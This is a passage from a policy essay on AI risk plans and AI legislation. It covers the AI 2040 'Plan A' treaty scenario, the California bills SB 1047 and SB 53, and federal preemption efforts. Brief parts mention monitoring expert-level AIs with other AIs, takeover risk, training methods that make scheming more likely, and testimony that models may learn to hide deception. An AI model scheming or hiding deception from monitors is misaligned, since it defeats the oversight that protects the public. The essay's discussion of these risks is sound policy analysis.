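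So a weak plan's political effect can matter nearly as much as its technical effect, and can decide whether the plan does good or harm. But for a plan that lowers n by five points, a change of two points in either direction makes little difference. People who propose modest plans therefore have the strongest reason to be clear about the plans' limits. Hobbhahn, for instance, might do more good by persuading one senator that his measures are insufficient than by persuading one engineer to adopt them.

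The calculation treats a plan as a single thing, but d comes from carrying out the plan and e comes from what people say about it. Researchers can develop cheap safeguards without announcing that legislation is hopeless. They can also use the plan's first paragraph to say what governments should do. Authors can therefore avoid most of the political damage that critics fear while giving up little safety, and the break-even figure doesn't excuse an author who could easily avoid that damage.

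The model also leaves out several other things:

- Governments have more than two options. A law that requires audits would do less than an international agreement and more than nothing, and a plan might make the weaker law more likely and the stronger one less so.
- Technical work may help even if governments act. If a plan also lowered w by one point, the 2.4-point break-even figure would rise to 2.6.
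- The people who write and carry out the plan could have done something else. With these numbers, raising the chance of government action by 2.4 points would reduce risk as much as lowering n by one point.
- Takeover is not the only danger. A company that keeps its AI under control might gain enormous power, and a plan that makes this company safer could do nothing about that.

Nobody has measured d or e for any actual plan. Web searches turn up no lawmaker who has cited Hobbhahn's post, so it probably had almost no effect on q, but it may have had almost no effect on n either.

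### A plan that starts with government

Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026. *Plan A* reverses the no-regulation assumption. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the United States makes only good choices in this scenario, while every other country behaves realistically, even if that means trying to thwart the United States.

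AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends an international deal to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at everything. In the scenario, the United States and China reach the deal in 2029, a year before companies would have built superintelligence, and delay its development until 2040. Companies have to make their AI research public, which *AI 2040* calls total research transparency. This lets dozens of other companies catch up and lets outsiders check what is happening.

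The deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Alexander describes three steps. First, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design or make them. Then they track down existing chips, most of which are in huge data centres that are hard to hide. The authors estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of them. Finally, the governments move the chips to licensed data centres where each side can send auditors. Companies keep training and selling AI, but only up to a capability limit that both countries raise together.

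In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres, where other AIs watch everything the systems do, and use them for alignment research for several years. AI 2040 argues against waiting much longer, because arms control agreements tend to collapse eventually, as New START did in 2026, and a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might build a decisive weapon after a little more than a decade. Computing power also gets cheaper, so eventually someone could train dangerous AI on equipment too small to find.

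Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't listed as an author, best remembers one of Kokotajlo's reasons for publishing the plan. Kokotajlo wanted it to be a minimum standard for judging politicians. When a politician proposes banning data centres or gutting safety rules to compete with China, voters should ask where this would lead and whether the result would be as good as Plan A. If not, they should consider demanding something better. The plan could be useful in this way even if no politician adopts it.

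AI 2040 doesn't expect the US government to follow its advice. According to Timewell (2026), it puts the chance of Plan A at 3–15% and considers Plan D the most likely path, at 25–50%. Its plan letters don't exactly match Greenblatt's. Plan D in AI 2040 is roughly the race that ends badly in AI 2027, and AI 2040 also includes a Plan S, absent from Greenblatt's ranking, that would halt progress for much longer than Plan A.

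### Is it realistic?

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. He adds that *AI 2040*'s authors give the deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with their 3–15% estimate for Plan A, this implies roughly a 2–8% chance that governments make the deal and it holds for a decade.

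I think Friedman is right about what the scenario leaves out.

AI 2040 can show whether a deal between the US and China would work once both had signed it, but it can't show how to get a reluctant president to propose one. It argues that China would agree because China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. This makes US agreement harder to explain, because a country that is winning has less reason to accept a tie. In the scenario, a series of alarming events persuades the US government that it has lost control of the situation.

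Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and used to work for the UK government, published a longer criticism. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by members of the AI Futures Project, quotes most of it. Krier calls Plan A very unrealistic and politically naive. He asks what would happen to Taiwan, and whether the authors know how the Chinese state works, since they expect the public in both countries to see what regulators are doing and why. The authors reply that the present situation is terrible for China and that its leaders will realise this as AI improves. That would explain China's motive, but not why its government would let the public watch its regulators.

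Krier also fears that the plan would give governments tools to repress people, since it includes devices that monitor data centres and powers to shut down most of the computing used for training. The authors answer that the US government can already see into data centres, and that a president can commandeer a company or block a model with export controls. The monitoring would let the public and other countries see what only the government can see now. One commenter was unconvinced, because using these existing powers takes a lot of political capital and the government may lose in court.

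Another of Krier's objections is close to the reassurance argument. He points out that companies, academics and non-profits are already working on many of the plan's mechanisms, such as outside audits, tests for dangerous capabilities and monitoring of a model's written reasoning. He would rather let societies adapt by trial and error, with precautions for a few risks such as biological weapons. But he also says well-designed regulation can be desirable, so he isn't claiming that companies have safety handled. The authors count the existing work in their plan's favour, and say ten extra years would allow far more time for trial and error than a race would. They conclude that Krier is in practice advocating something like Plan D.

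They conceded that they don't much like their own proposal for a heavy tax on AI persuasion and wish they had separated description from recommendation more clearly. Several readers still thought the reply was unfair. One found it too angry and said it made them think more favourably of Krier, and another noted that some of the "false representations" it lists look like ordinary disagreements. Many exchanges like this one would hurt a plan that needs broad political support.

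### Could regulators do what the plan asks?

Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a more practical difficulty. Plan A requires regulators to slow down improvements in algorithms as well as control chips. One commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a training method with too little detail, and academics starting to suspect that it makes AI more capable. In this scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they care about an ocean data centre harming fish. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, several other companies have probably copied the method. A month later there are signs that the method makes scheming more likely, but the president is busy with a war and a speech about the data centre's harm to fish.

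The commenter doubted that regulators could slow progress more than twofold in this way, and preferred to dismantle the factories and machines that produce advanced chips, because governments are better at controlling physical objects and rebuilding the supply chain might take 10–20 years if the deal failed. One author replied that this might be at least as good as Plan A, but worried that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would have a bigger advantage if hardly anyone else had any.

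Making research public was also supposed to slow progress in algorithms, since a company has less reason to invest in a new algorithm if its rivals can read about it. But researchers like to publish, so openness might attract them. According to another commenter, Romeo Dean accepted this point on a podcast and said that most of the slowdown in algorithms would have to come from regulation. Plan A therefore needs a capable regulator as well as a treaty. In the scenario, a wise American government supplies both.

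### Is it too strange?

Alexander reports that the authors moved a discussion of how to divide up the galaxies out of the main text because they worried that Washington policymakers would find it weird. The main text still includes annual payments to every American that reach $1.6 million in 2035. The forum reader who wondered who such documents were for suspected that much of it was too outlandish to persuade politicians.

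One advantage of a minimal plan is that officials can understand a request to monitor AI systems or protect model weights without believing anything about superintelligence, whereas Plan A makes sense only to people who think superintelligence is possible and fairly close. But critics can't easily accuse Plan A of suggesting that industry has safety under control, because its authors say that AI companies have no remotely adequate plan.

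AI 2040 even includes a plan for companies that get little help from government, in a supplement that gives a roadmap for aligning AI. An author explained in the AI Futures Project's forum discussion that they wrote it from a Plan C perspective, with much less lead time than in Plan A. The roadmap covers how long a company should keep making its AI more capable and when it should hand safety research over to the AI. A lobbyist could quote it by itself, as with any minimal plan, but anyone who looked it up would find it attached to a long argument that companies shouldn't be in this position. That makes it a good model for authors who want to help companies without discouraging regulation.

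### Did policymakers prefer plans that include government?

The AI Futures Project's work had already reached senior politicians before it published Plan A. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read AI 2027 and that it worried him, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*. AI 2027 was a forecast, so his interest shows that a vivid story about danger can reach the White House, but it doesn't show that a detailed policy proposal can.

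After publishing AI 2040, the team made its ideas easier for officials to use. Timewell reports that it released tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August and a one-page policy summary in September. On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. In his five-minute talk, reproduced in Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he mentioned neither Plan A nor a deal with China. He asked for much more transparency from AI companies and for the government to redirect computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share.

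His testimony included a clear exposure argument. He said that the heads of leading AI companies had agreed on the need to slow down but hadn't meaningfully done so, and that the US government should therefore intervene. He also complained that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, with six days on the premises. Both points concern the failings of voluntary action, and he made them directly to legislators, though they may not change any bill.

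Hobbhahn testified to the same subcommittee on the same day. Hobbhahn (2026), *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, warns that tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse and proposes four steps to take before models learn to hide their deception. Hobbhahn, whose plan assumed no major legislation, got the same hearing as a witness who co-wrote a plan that depends on government. Assuming government inaction in 2025 didn't stop him from asking for action in 2026.

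The hearing followed incidents in which AI agents had attacked other organisations' systems, and both men run organisations that study this kind of danger. The senators might well have invited them even if neither had published a plan, so the invitation can't be credited to either plan.

The Trump administration has shown some interest in cooperating with China, but on a much smaller scale than Plan A, which would let Chinese auditors into American data centres. In early October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would propose a joint warning system for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Officials could easily have thought of this without reading AI 2040.

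Kokotajlo may not have expected quick results. According to tportal, he told the press that a US president would one day panic about AI, and that he hoped ideas such as Plan A would be part of public debate by then. Alexander makes the same case, citing the economist Milton Friedman, who thought real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. Three months after publication, it is too soon to tell whether Plan A will be that plan.

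## Voluntary commitments in the fight over California's AI safety bills

California's legislature has passed two bills on the safety of frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. Developers had made promises to the White House and at the Seoul summit before either bill reached him, so opponents could argue that a law was unnecessary. A few came close to arguing this but gave much more space to other objections. Supporters cited the same promises as a reason to pass the bills.

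### The dispute in 2023

People worried about AI risk had already argued about this in autumn 2023, after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Some, including Leahy and Gabe, thought such policies would delay a law.

Paul Christiano agreed that even very good policies would leave a lot of risk, and that a lasting worldwide pause would reduce it further. But he thought a pause would have serious drawbacks and be hard to achieve, and he didn't want it to be the only option. Holden Karnofsky wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. Since it wasn't, he supported safety frameworks as a compromise with people less worried than he was, and thought the risks of compromising were manageable.

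Neither man offered the frameworks as a replacement for law, and Karnofsky's playbook had described how regulators might copy them. Critics expected opponents of the next bill to cite companies' promises as a reason to reject it, while defenders expected its authors to use those promises as a first draft. Both could happen at once.

### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of his later bill, also summarises SB 1047. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical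 harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors. Companies that rent out large amounts of computing power would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. If a model caused death, injury or certain other harms, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for later offences. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fine for a first offence would have been $10 million.

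### The main objections

Business groups objected most to liability. The California Chamber of Commerce and 13 other groups complained in their letter *Request for Veto* (CalChamber, 2024) that a developer could be liable for harm from a model that somebody else had altered. They compared this to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous car around the engine. Two technology trade associations, SIIA and CTA, added in *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that there were no standards yet for measuring the risks, so developers would have to anticipate every possible misuse. NetChoice (2024) and its co-signers thought the bill should have targeted the misuse of models instead of their development.

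The second objection was that California would lose its lead in AI. OpenAI (2024) warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. CalChamber thought other countries might come to dominate AI and might not follow California's rules.

A third objection concerned open models, which anyone can download and change. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren expected companies to stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what other people did with them. She also thought that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer might switch off, and she considered the science of AI safety too immature to support the bill's requirements.

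Finally, most opponents thought regulating frontier AI was a job for the federal government. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), both members of Congress from California, wrote that the state should defer to federal legislators. They also made a version of the futility argument, writing that the bill would do little to stop anyone from making a weapon because developers could still release an open model in another state and people in California could download it.

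### How opponents used companies' commitments

The earliest of these letters mentioned commitments for the opposite purpose. In May 2024, SIIA (2024) and nine other groups, including CalChamber, told state senators that SB 1047 went further than any voluntary commitment, federal guidance or foreign law so far. Although they were objecting to an early version of the bill, their claim makes it harder to argue that the commitments could replace it, because companies' promises can replace a much more demanding bill only if the extra demands aren't worth having.

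By August, opponents were citing the commitments to support their case. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), a two-page message asking Assembly members to vote no, mentioned the White House commitments in its first bullet point. The groups wrote that they wanted a national approach and that this was why many of their members had signed them. In the September letter, CalChamber listed the commitments among several federal and state efforts its members supported. It offered to back "something similar" in California the following year, through an executive order or a bill.

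CalChamber repeated this offer in February 2025 in *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI*. It said it was open to supporting either reasonable safety frameworks that didn't regulate AI models themselves or "voluntary commitments via an executive order or bill". This is the clearest case in these documents of a lobby group recommending a voluntary measure where legislators had proposed a binding one.

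CalChamber presented the commitments as evidence of good faith and as part of a federal effort that California should not disrupt. This still isn't quite the reassurance argument, because CalChamber called regulatory efforts on AI safety critical and didn't claim that companies had the risk under control. But a busy legislator might well have heard it as "the companies are dealing with it".

OpenAI came somewhat closer. It mentioned the White House commitments twice, and wrote that they had reinforced its existing practices and helped standardise safety efforts across the industry. This was under a heading about existing federal efforts, and OpenAI's main request was for federal regulation. SIIA and CTA didn't mention the commitments, but they described leading companies' work with the federal AI Safety Institute as a sensible way to make frontier models safer while the science of measuring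 risk was still new.

The table shows which objections appeared in six of the letters.

| Letter (2024) | Cost or liability | Competitiveness | Open models | Federal role | Companies' voluntary efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIIA and others, May | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only to say that the bill went further |
| House Science Committee Democrats, 7 August | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | Briefly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
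| OpenAI, 21 August | No | Yes | Briefly | Yes | White House commitments |
| SIIA and CTA, 30 August | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Work with the AI Safety Institute |
| CalChamber, 6 September | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | White House commitments |

The commitments take up two sentences of CalChamber's several-page September letter. CalChamber could have sent nearly the same letter if the White House had never obtained the commitments. The same is true of OpenAI's letter, which relied mostly on arguments about national security and competition with China.

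None of the six letters cites the Responsible Scaling Policy or any other company's safety framework, although critics in 2023 had feared that opponents of regulation would use the frameworks this way. The opponents preferred to cite promises that a president had obtained, perhaps because these sounded more official than a company's own policy. Lobbyists may have used the frameworks in private meetings, as Leahy and Gabe claimed, but these letters can't show that.

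### Newsom's veto

Senator Scott Wiener's office complained in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The complaint is fair. Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill would cover only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and where people use them.

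Newsom did not mention companies' commitments. He disagreed with people who said that there was no problem to solve or that California had no role in solving it. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe. He is unlikely to have written this if he thought companies had safety handled, though he might have said something different in private.

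Two of the opponents' other points do appear in Newsom's message. CalChamber had complained that the bill judged a model's risk by its size, and Lofgren had complained about the lack of evidence. Newsom may have taken these points from the letters or reached them himself. Like CalChamber, he mentioned that the AI Safety Institute was developing guidance on national security risks, but he cited it only as one example of expert work that could inform policy.

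One of Newsom's reasons for the veto resembles the critics' worry about safety frameworks. He feared that a law covering only the biggest models could give the public "a false sense of security". But he could have signed the bill and asked the legislature to extend it to smaller models later. The veto avoided false reassurance, but it also left the public without the bill's safeguards.

After the veto, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were both making progress on AI governance (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*). Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) quotes a letter reminding members of Congress that they had cited federal work as an alternative to the bill. Less than four months after the veto, President Trump revoked the executive order that CalChamber and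 OpenAI had both cited. The bill's opponents probably didn't expect this, but the revocation shows why a promise of federal action is a poor substitute for a state law that already has enough votes.

### The same commitments as a reason for the law

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI responsibly. The day after OpenAI announced its opposition to SB 1047, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, told Newsom and legislative leaders that developers had already agreed, at the White House and in Seoul, to most of what the bill required. They wrote that the main difference was that the bill would make companies show the public that they were keeping their promises, and would hold them accountable if they didn't.

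In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, Aguirre (2024) made the same argument on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. He said the bill "simply aimed to hold the largest AI companies accountable" for their voluntary commitments. Wiener called the commitments admirable but said that such promises aren't enforceable and rarely work out well for the public.

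Aguirre overstated his case. Companies had promised to test their models and protect them from theft, but they hadn't agreed to a state board, checks on people who rent computing power, or fines based on training costs. Saunders and Kokotajlo were more accurate when they wrote that companies had "largely" agreed to the requirements. A careful supporter could have said that the bill's central duties were similar to the commitments but its enforcement was new.

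Saunders and Kokotajlo also thought that OpenAI's opposition to the bill raised questions about the strength of its commitments. They may be partly right, but a company can intend to keep a promise and still object to fines for breaking it, especially if it thinks the law is vague. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision. This is nearly right. OpenAI objected to giving state agencies responsibility for national security risks, but it didn't say which safety duties it would find hard to carry out.

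Anthropic had its own safety framework and took a different position from OpenAI. According to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain of this. Anthropic had asked for some of the amendments. Evidently, a company can publish a safety framework without using it to argue against regulation.

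It also mattered whether companies were keeping their promises. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures. Two months after the veto, Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, asked the seven companies that first signed the White House commitments what they had done. Six gave details, such as testing by outside experts before release, and a Biden adviser said companies had kept their promise to publish reports on major new systems. But Miller noticed that none of the companies mentioned an audit, which SB 1047 would have required every year.

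Former insiders also made the exposure argument to Congress. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate subcommittee that her time on the board had taught her how fragile internal safeguards are when money is at stake, and that policymakers therefore had to step in.

In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) took a middle position that I find persuasive. They called voluntary commitments steps in the right direction and wanted companies to have room to experiment, but thought the law should set a minimum standard of openness and care. They also noted that developers already had a legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, and thought SB 1047 would mostly have clarified what that duty meant for AI.

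### SB 53 turns safety frameworks into a legal duty

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. It was a much weaker bill. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and the heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer has to:

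- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- report on its risk assessments when it releases a new model;
- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally;
- tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, but it doesn't set how safe a model must be. In its framework, a developer must explain, for example, how it decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous and how it protects model weights from theft. The developer chooses these methods and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This freedom became important when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026.

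SB 53 enforces a company's promises without requiring it to promise much. A developer could be fined for continuing to train a model under conditions in which its framework says it will stop, but it could continue without breaking its framework if it had never made that promise. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make their frameworks vague, although they also have to consider their reputation. This incentive may be weak, because the fine is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

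The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued against leaving disclosure to companies because the reports developers already published on their models varied so much in detail that some models could falsely appear safer than others. The committee also cited the experts' comparison with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about lung cancer. It therefore used the gaps in a voluntary practice as a reason for a legal duty, as the exposure argument predicts.

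Senator Scott Wiener's office said in a September 2025 press release, *What They Are Saying*, that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" so that every large company would have to meet the same standard. Wiener no longer had to argue that the bill went only slightly beyond existing promises. In a letter that the committee reproduced, Anthropic agreed that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. It warned that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

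This reverses the reassurance argument by treating good voluntary practice as fragile and in need of a law to protect it. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since a company that already pays for a safety framework loses little if its rivals have to pay for one too. Anthropic also praised SB 53 for avoiding the technical mandates it thought had plagued SB 1047. Its support shows that voluntary frameworks can make a modest law easier to pass, but is weak evidence of whether they would help a demanding one.

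Legislators had already weakened SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and focused the bill further on large companies by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. CalChamber and two technology trade groups still wanted changes. They said that the bill left out small developers with powerful models, endangered trade secrets and punished paperwork errors too harshly. They didn't cite voluntary commitments in the passages that the committee reproduced, so those passages give no sign that the reassurance argument was responsible for weakening the bill.

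### OpenAI's letter of August 2025

OpenAI used its other commitments more ambitiously. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, a month before the legislature passed SB 53. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not name the bill. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had announced its intention to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for AI, which already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. OpenAI had also committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, to test its models for national security risks.

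Lehane asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU code, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. This differs from federal preemption because California would have chosen to accept these alternatives and could presumably have stopped accepting them later.

Lehane had some good reasons. If three governments each want a report on whether a model could help make a biological weapon, a developer's safety staff may have to write up the same tests in three ways. Federal testers can also use secret information and national security expertise that states don't have. He added that small companies can't bear the same costs as large ones, and that Chinese companies probably wouldn't obey state laws.

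The EU code is also more than a promise, because although companies choose whether to sign it, it exists to help them meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. So when Lehane cited the code, he was mostly arguing that another government already regulated OpenAI, which is a better argument than saying OpenAI could regulate itself.

The federal route was much weaker. Under Lehane's proposal, an agreement with a federal agency would have been enough even if the company never signed the EU code. An agreement to test models for national security risks doesn't protect whistleblowers or inform the public about how a company handles danger. It also might not last, because a new administration could lose interest in it. Accepting such agreements in place of California's own rules would have replaced a legal duty with a voluntary arrangement. This part of the letter comes close to the reassurance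 argument.

Another problem is that Lehane wanted California to count companies as compliant "when they sign" a parallel framework, and signing a framework is easier than following it. The public would also have had less to read. Wiener's office pointed out that EU law has companies disclose their safety plans privately to an agency, whereas SB 53 makes them publish a less detailed version.

Zach Stein-Perlman, whose project AI Lab Watch monitors AI companies' safety practices, saw the letter as opposition to SB 53 and called it wrong or deceitful. OpenAI did at least state openly in the letter what it wanted. But Lehane's description of OpenAI as a non-profit dedicated to building AI that benefits everyone is misleading, because it omits that the non-profit controlled a business that investors had valued at $157 billion the previous autumn. Stein-Perlman's own impression was that SB 53 was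 too weak to make much difference, but he deferred to experts who were more hopeful.

Lehane didn't get the exemption he wanted. The final bill lets a state agency accept federal laws, regulations or guidance in place of California's, which the committee thought might lead to a national system for reporting incidents. But the federal rules must address catastrophic risk and be at least as strict as SB 53. This deals with duplication without letting a company comply just by signing an agreement. The committee did not say whether this provision was related to OpenAI's letter.

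### Did the commitments delay a law or prepare one?

Both predictions from 2023 were partly right. Opponents of SB 1047 cited voluntary commitments, and CalChamber offered to support more of them instead of rules on models. Two years after Anthropic published its policy, California made such policies mandatory, much as Karnofsky had imagined.

The evidence that voluntary commitments prepared the way for regulation is stronger than the evidence that they delayed it. Wiener, Anthropic and the committee all linked SB 53 to what companies were already doing, and the law mainly requires a document that several of them had already written. The evidence for delay is a few sentences in letters full of other objections, and the veto message doesn't repeat them. The commitments also didn't stop the legislature from passing SB 1047. What happened in California gives Christiano only slight reason to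 reconsider his support for safety frameworks.

The frameworks may still have affected what kind of law passed. SB 1047 would have let the state take action against a developer that released an unreasonably dangerous model, while SB 53 mostly requires developers to explain their decisions and follow through on their commitments. Without any frameworks to copy, Wiener might have failed to pass a second bill, or he might have had to write stricter rules himself. Newsom's veto suggests that stricter rules would have struggled to become law, but we can't be sure.

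### Minimal plans in the California documents

None of these letters, messages and analyses cites a minimal plan by an independent researcher. Opponents of SB 1047 couldn't have cited Hobbhahn's plan or Shlegeris's, both published in January 2025, four months after the veto. They could have cited Karnofsky's playbook, but a set of commitments backed by the White House was more useful to them.

All three were available by the time of SB 53, but the committee cited none of them. The closest it came was a footnote citing the AI 2027 forecast of how soon human-level AI might arrive. The bill's registered supporters included the AI Futures Project, Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch and Redwood Research, where Shlegeris and Greenblatt had been working out what a handful of employees could do at a company that didn't care about safety.

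## Federal preemption and the claim that regulation is futile

Before California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, Republicans in Congress had tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. They wanted federal preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws. By December 2026 their campaign had lasted more than eighteen months without producing a statute. Its supporters had plenty of time to argue against state laws, so we can check how often they called such laws futile and whether they relied on safety researchers to support that claim.

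### The moratorium of 2025

On 22 May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) writes that the moratorium's supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China.

Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, championed the moratorium in the Senate. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans thought their own states had valuable AI rules and disliked risking popular internet grants. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn then agreed on a weaker version. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, this version would have applied for five years to states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal AI infrastructure funding.

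Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. She told MeriTalk that it could let big technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress shouldn't block state protections until it had passed its own. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with Cruz in the majority and only Thom Tillis opposed. The rest of the bill passed the Senate 51–50 and the House 218–214, and Trump signed it on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy.

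The Senate's 99–1 vote to strike the AI moratorium wasn't a vote for laws on frontier AI. In the Senate Commerce Committee's statement, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and hoped for a national framework.

### Pressure on the states

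By November, Republicans were again trying to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump then acted without Congress, signing the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) on 11 December. In it, he boasted of revoking his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), as replying that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

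A president can still discourage states from passing AI laws. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It had cleared a House committee without dissent, but died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the administration with helping to stop it.

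In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law that relies largely on notices, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had asked him to veto it.

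Meanwhile, the administration kept seeking a national rule. In its legislative framework of 20 March, it called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as already preempted where they conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

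### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

In Congress, preemption gradually became part of a trade. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze in a House discussion draft.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan and the Republican Scott Franklin among its sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties varying by developer size. In return, states could not add their own developer requirements on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The 2025 moratorium included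 no such federal rules.

The terms changed again after the midterm elections of 3 November, in which Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. Trahan then published a plan to turn the bill's preemption clause into a floor, so that federal law would override weaker state laws but not stronger ones. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

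In early December 2026, the federal government had an executive order, a framework, a proposed agency statement and a bill that its sponsors were still rewriting. None of these is a statute that overrides state AI laws. The new Congress meets in January, but Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need to get through the Senate, and Trump can veto what passes.

### The complaint about conflicting rules

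CCIA's main argument for preemption is that companies can't easily follow fifty sets of rules. At a debate on 1 December, its chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do so. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also reports that Schruers worried that states would define AI products differently and that small businesses would bear the heaviest costs.

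This is not a futility argument, because a company struggles with contradictory laws only if they affect what it does. The obvious remedy for contradictory laws is one good law. Schruers himself said preemption for its own sake wasn't the objective, and the panellists agreed that AI needs more oversight.

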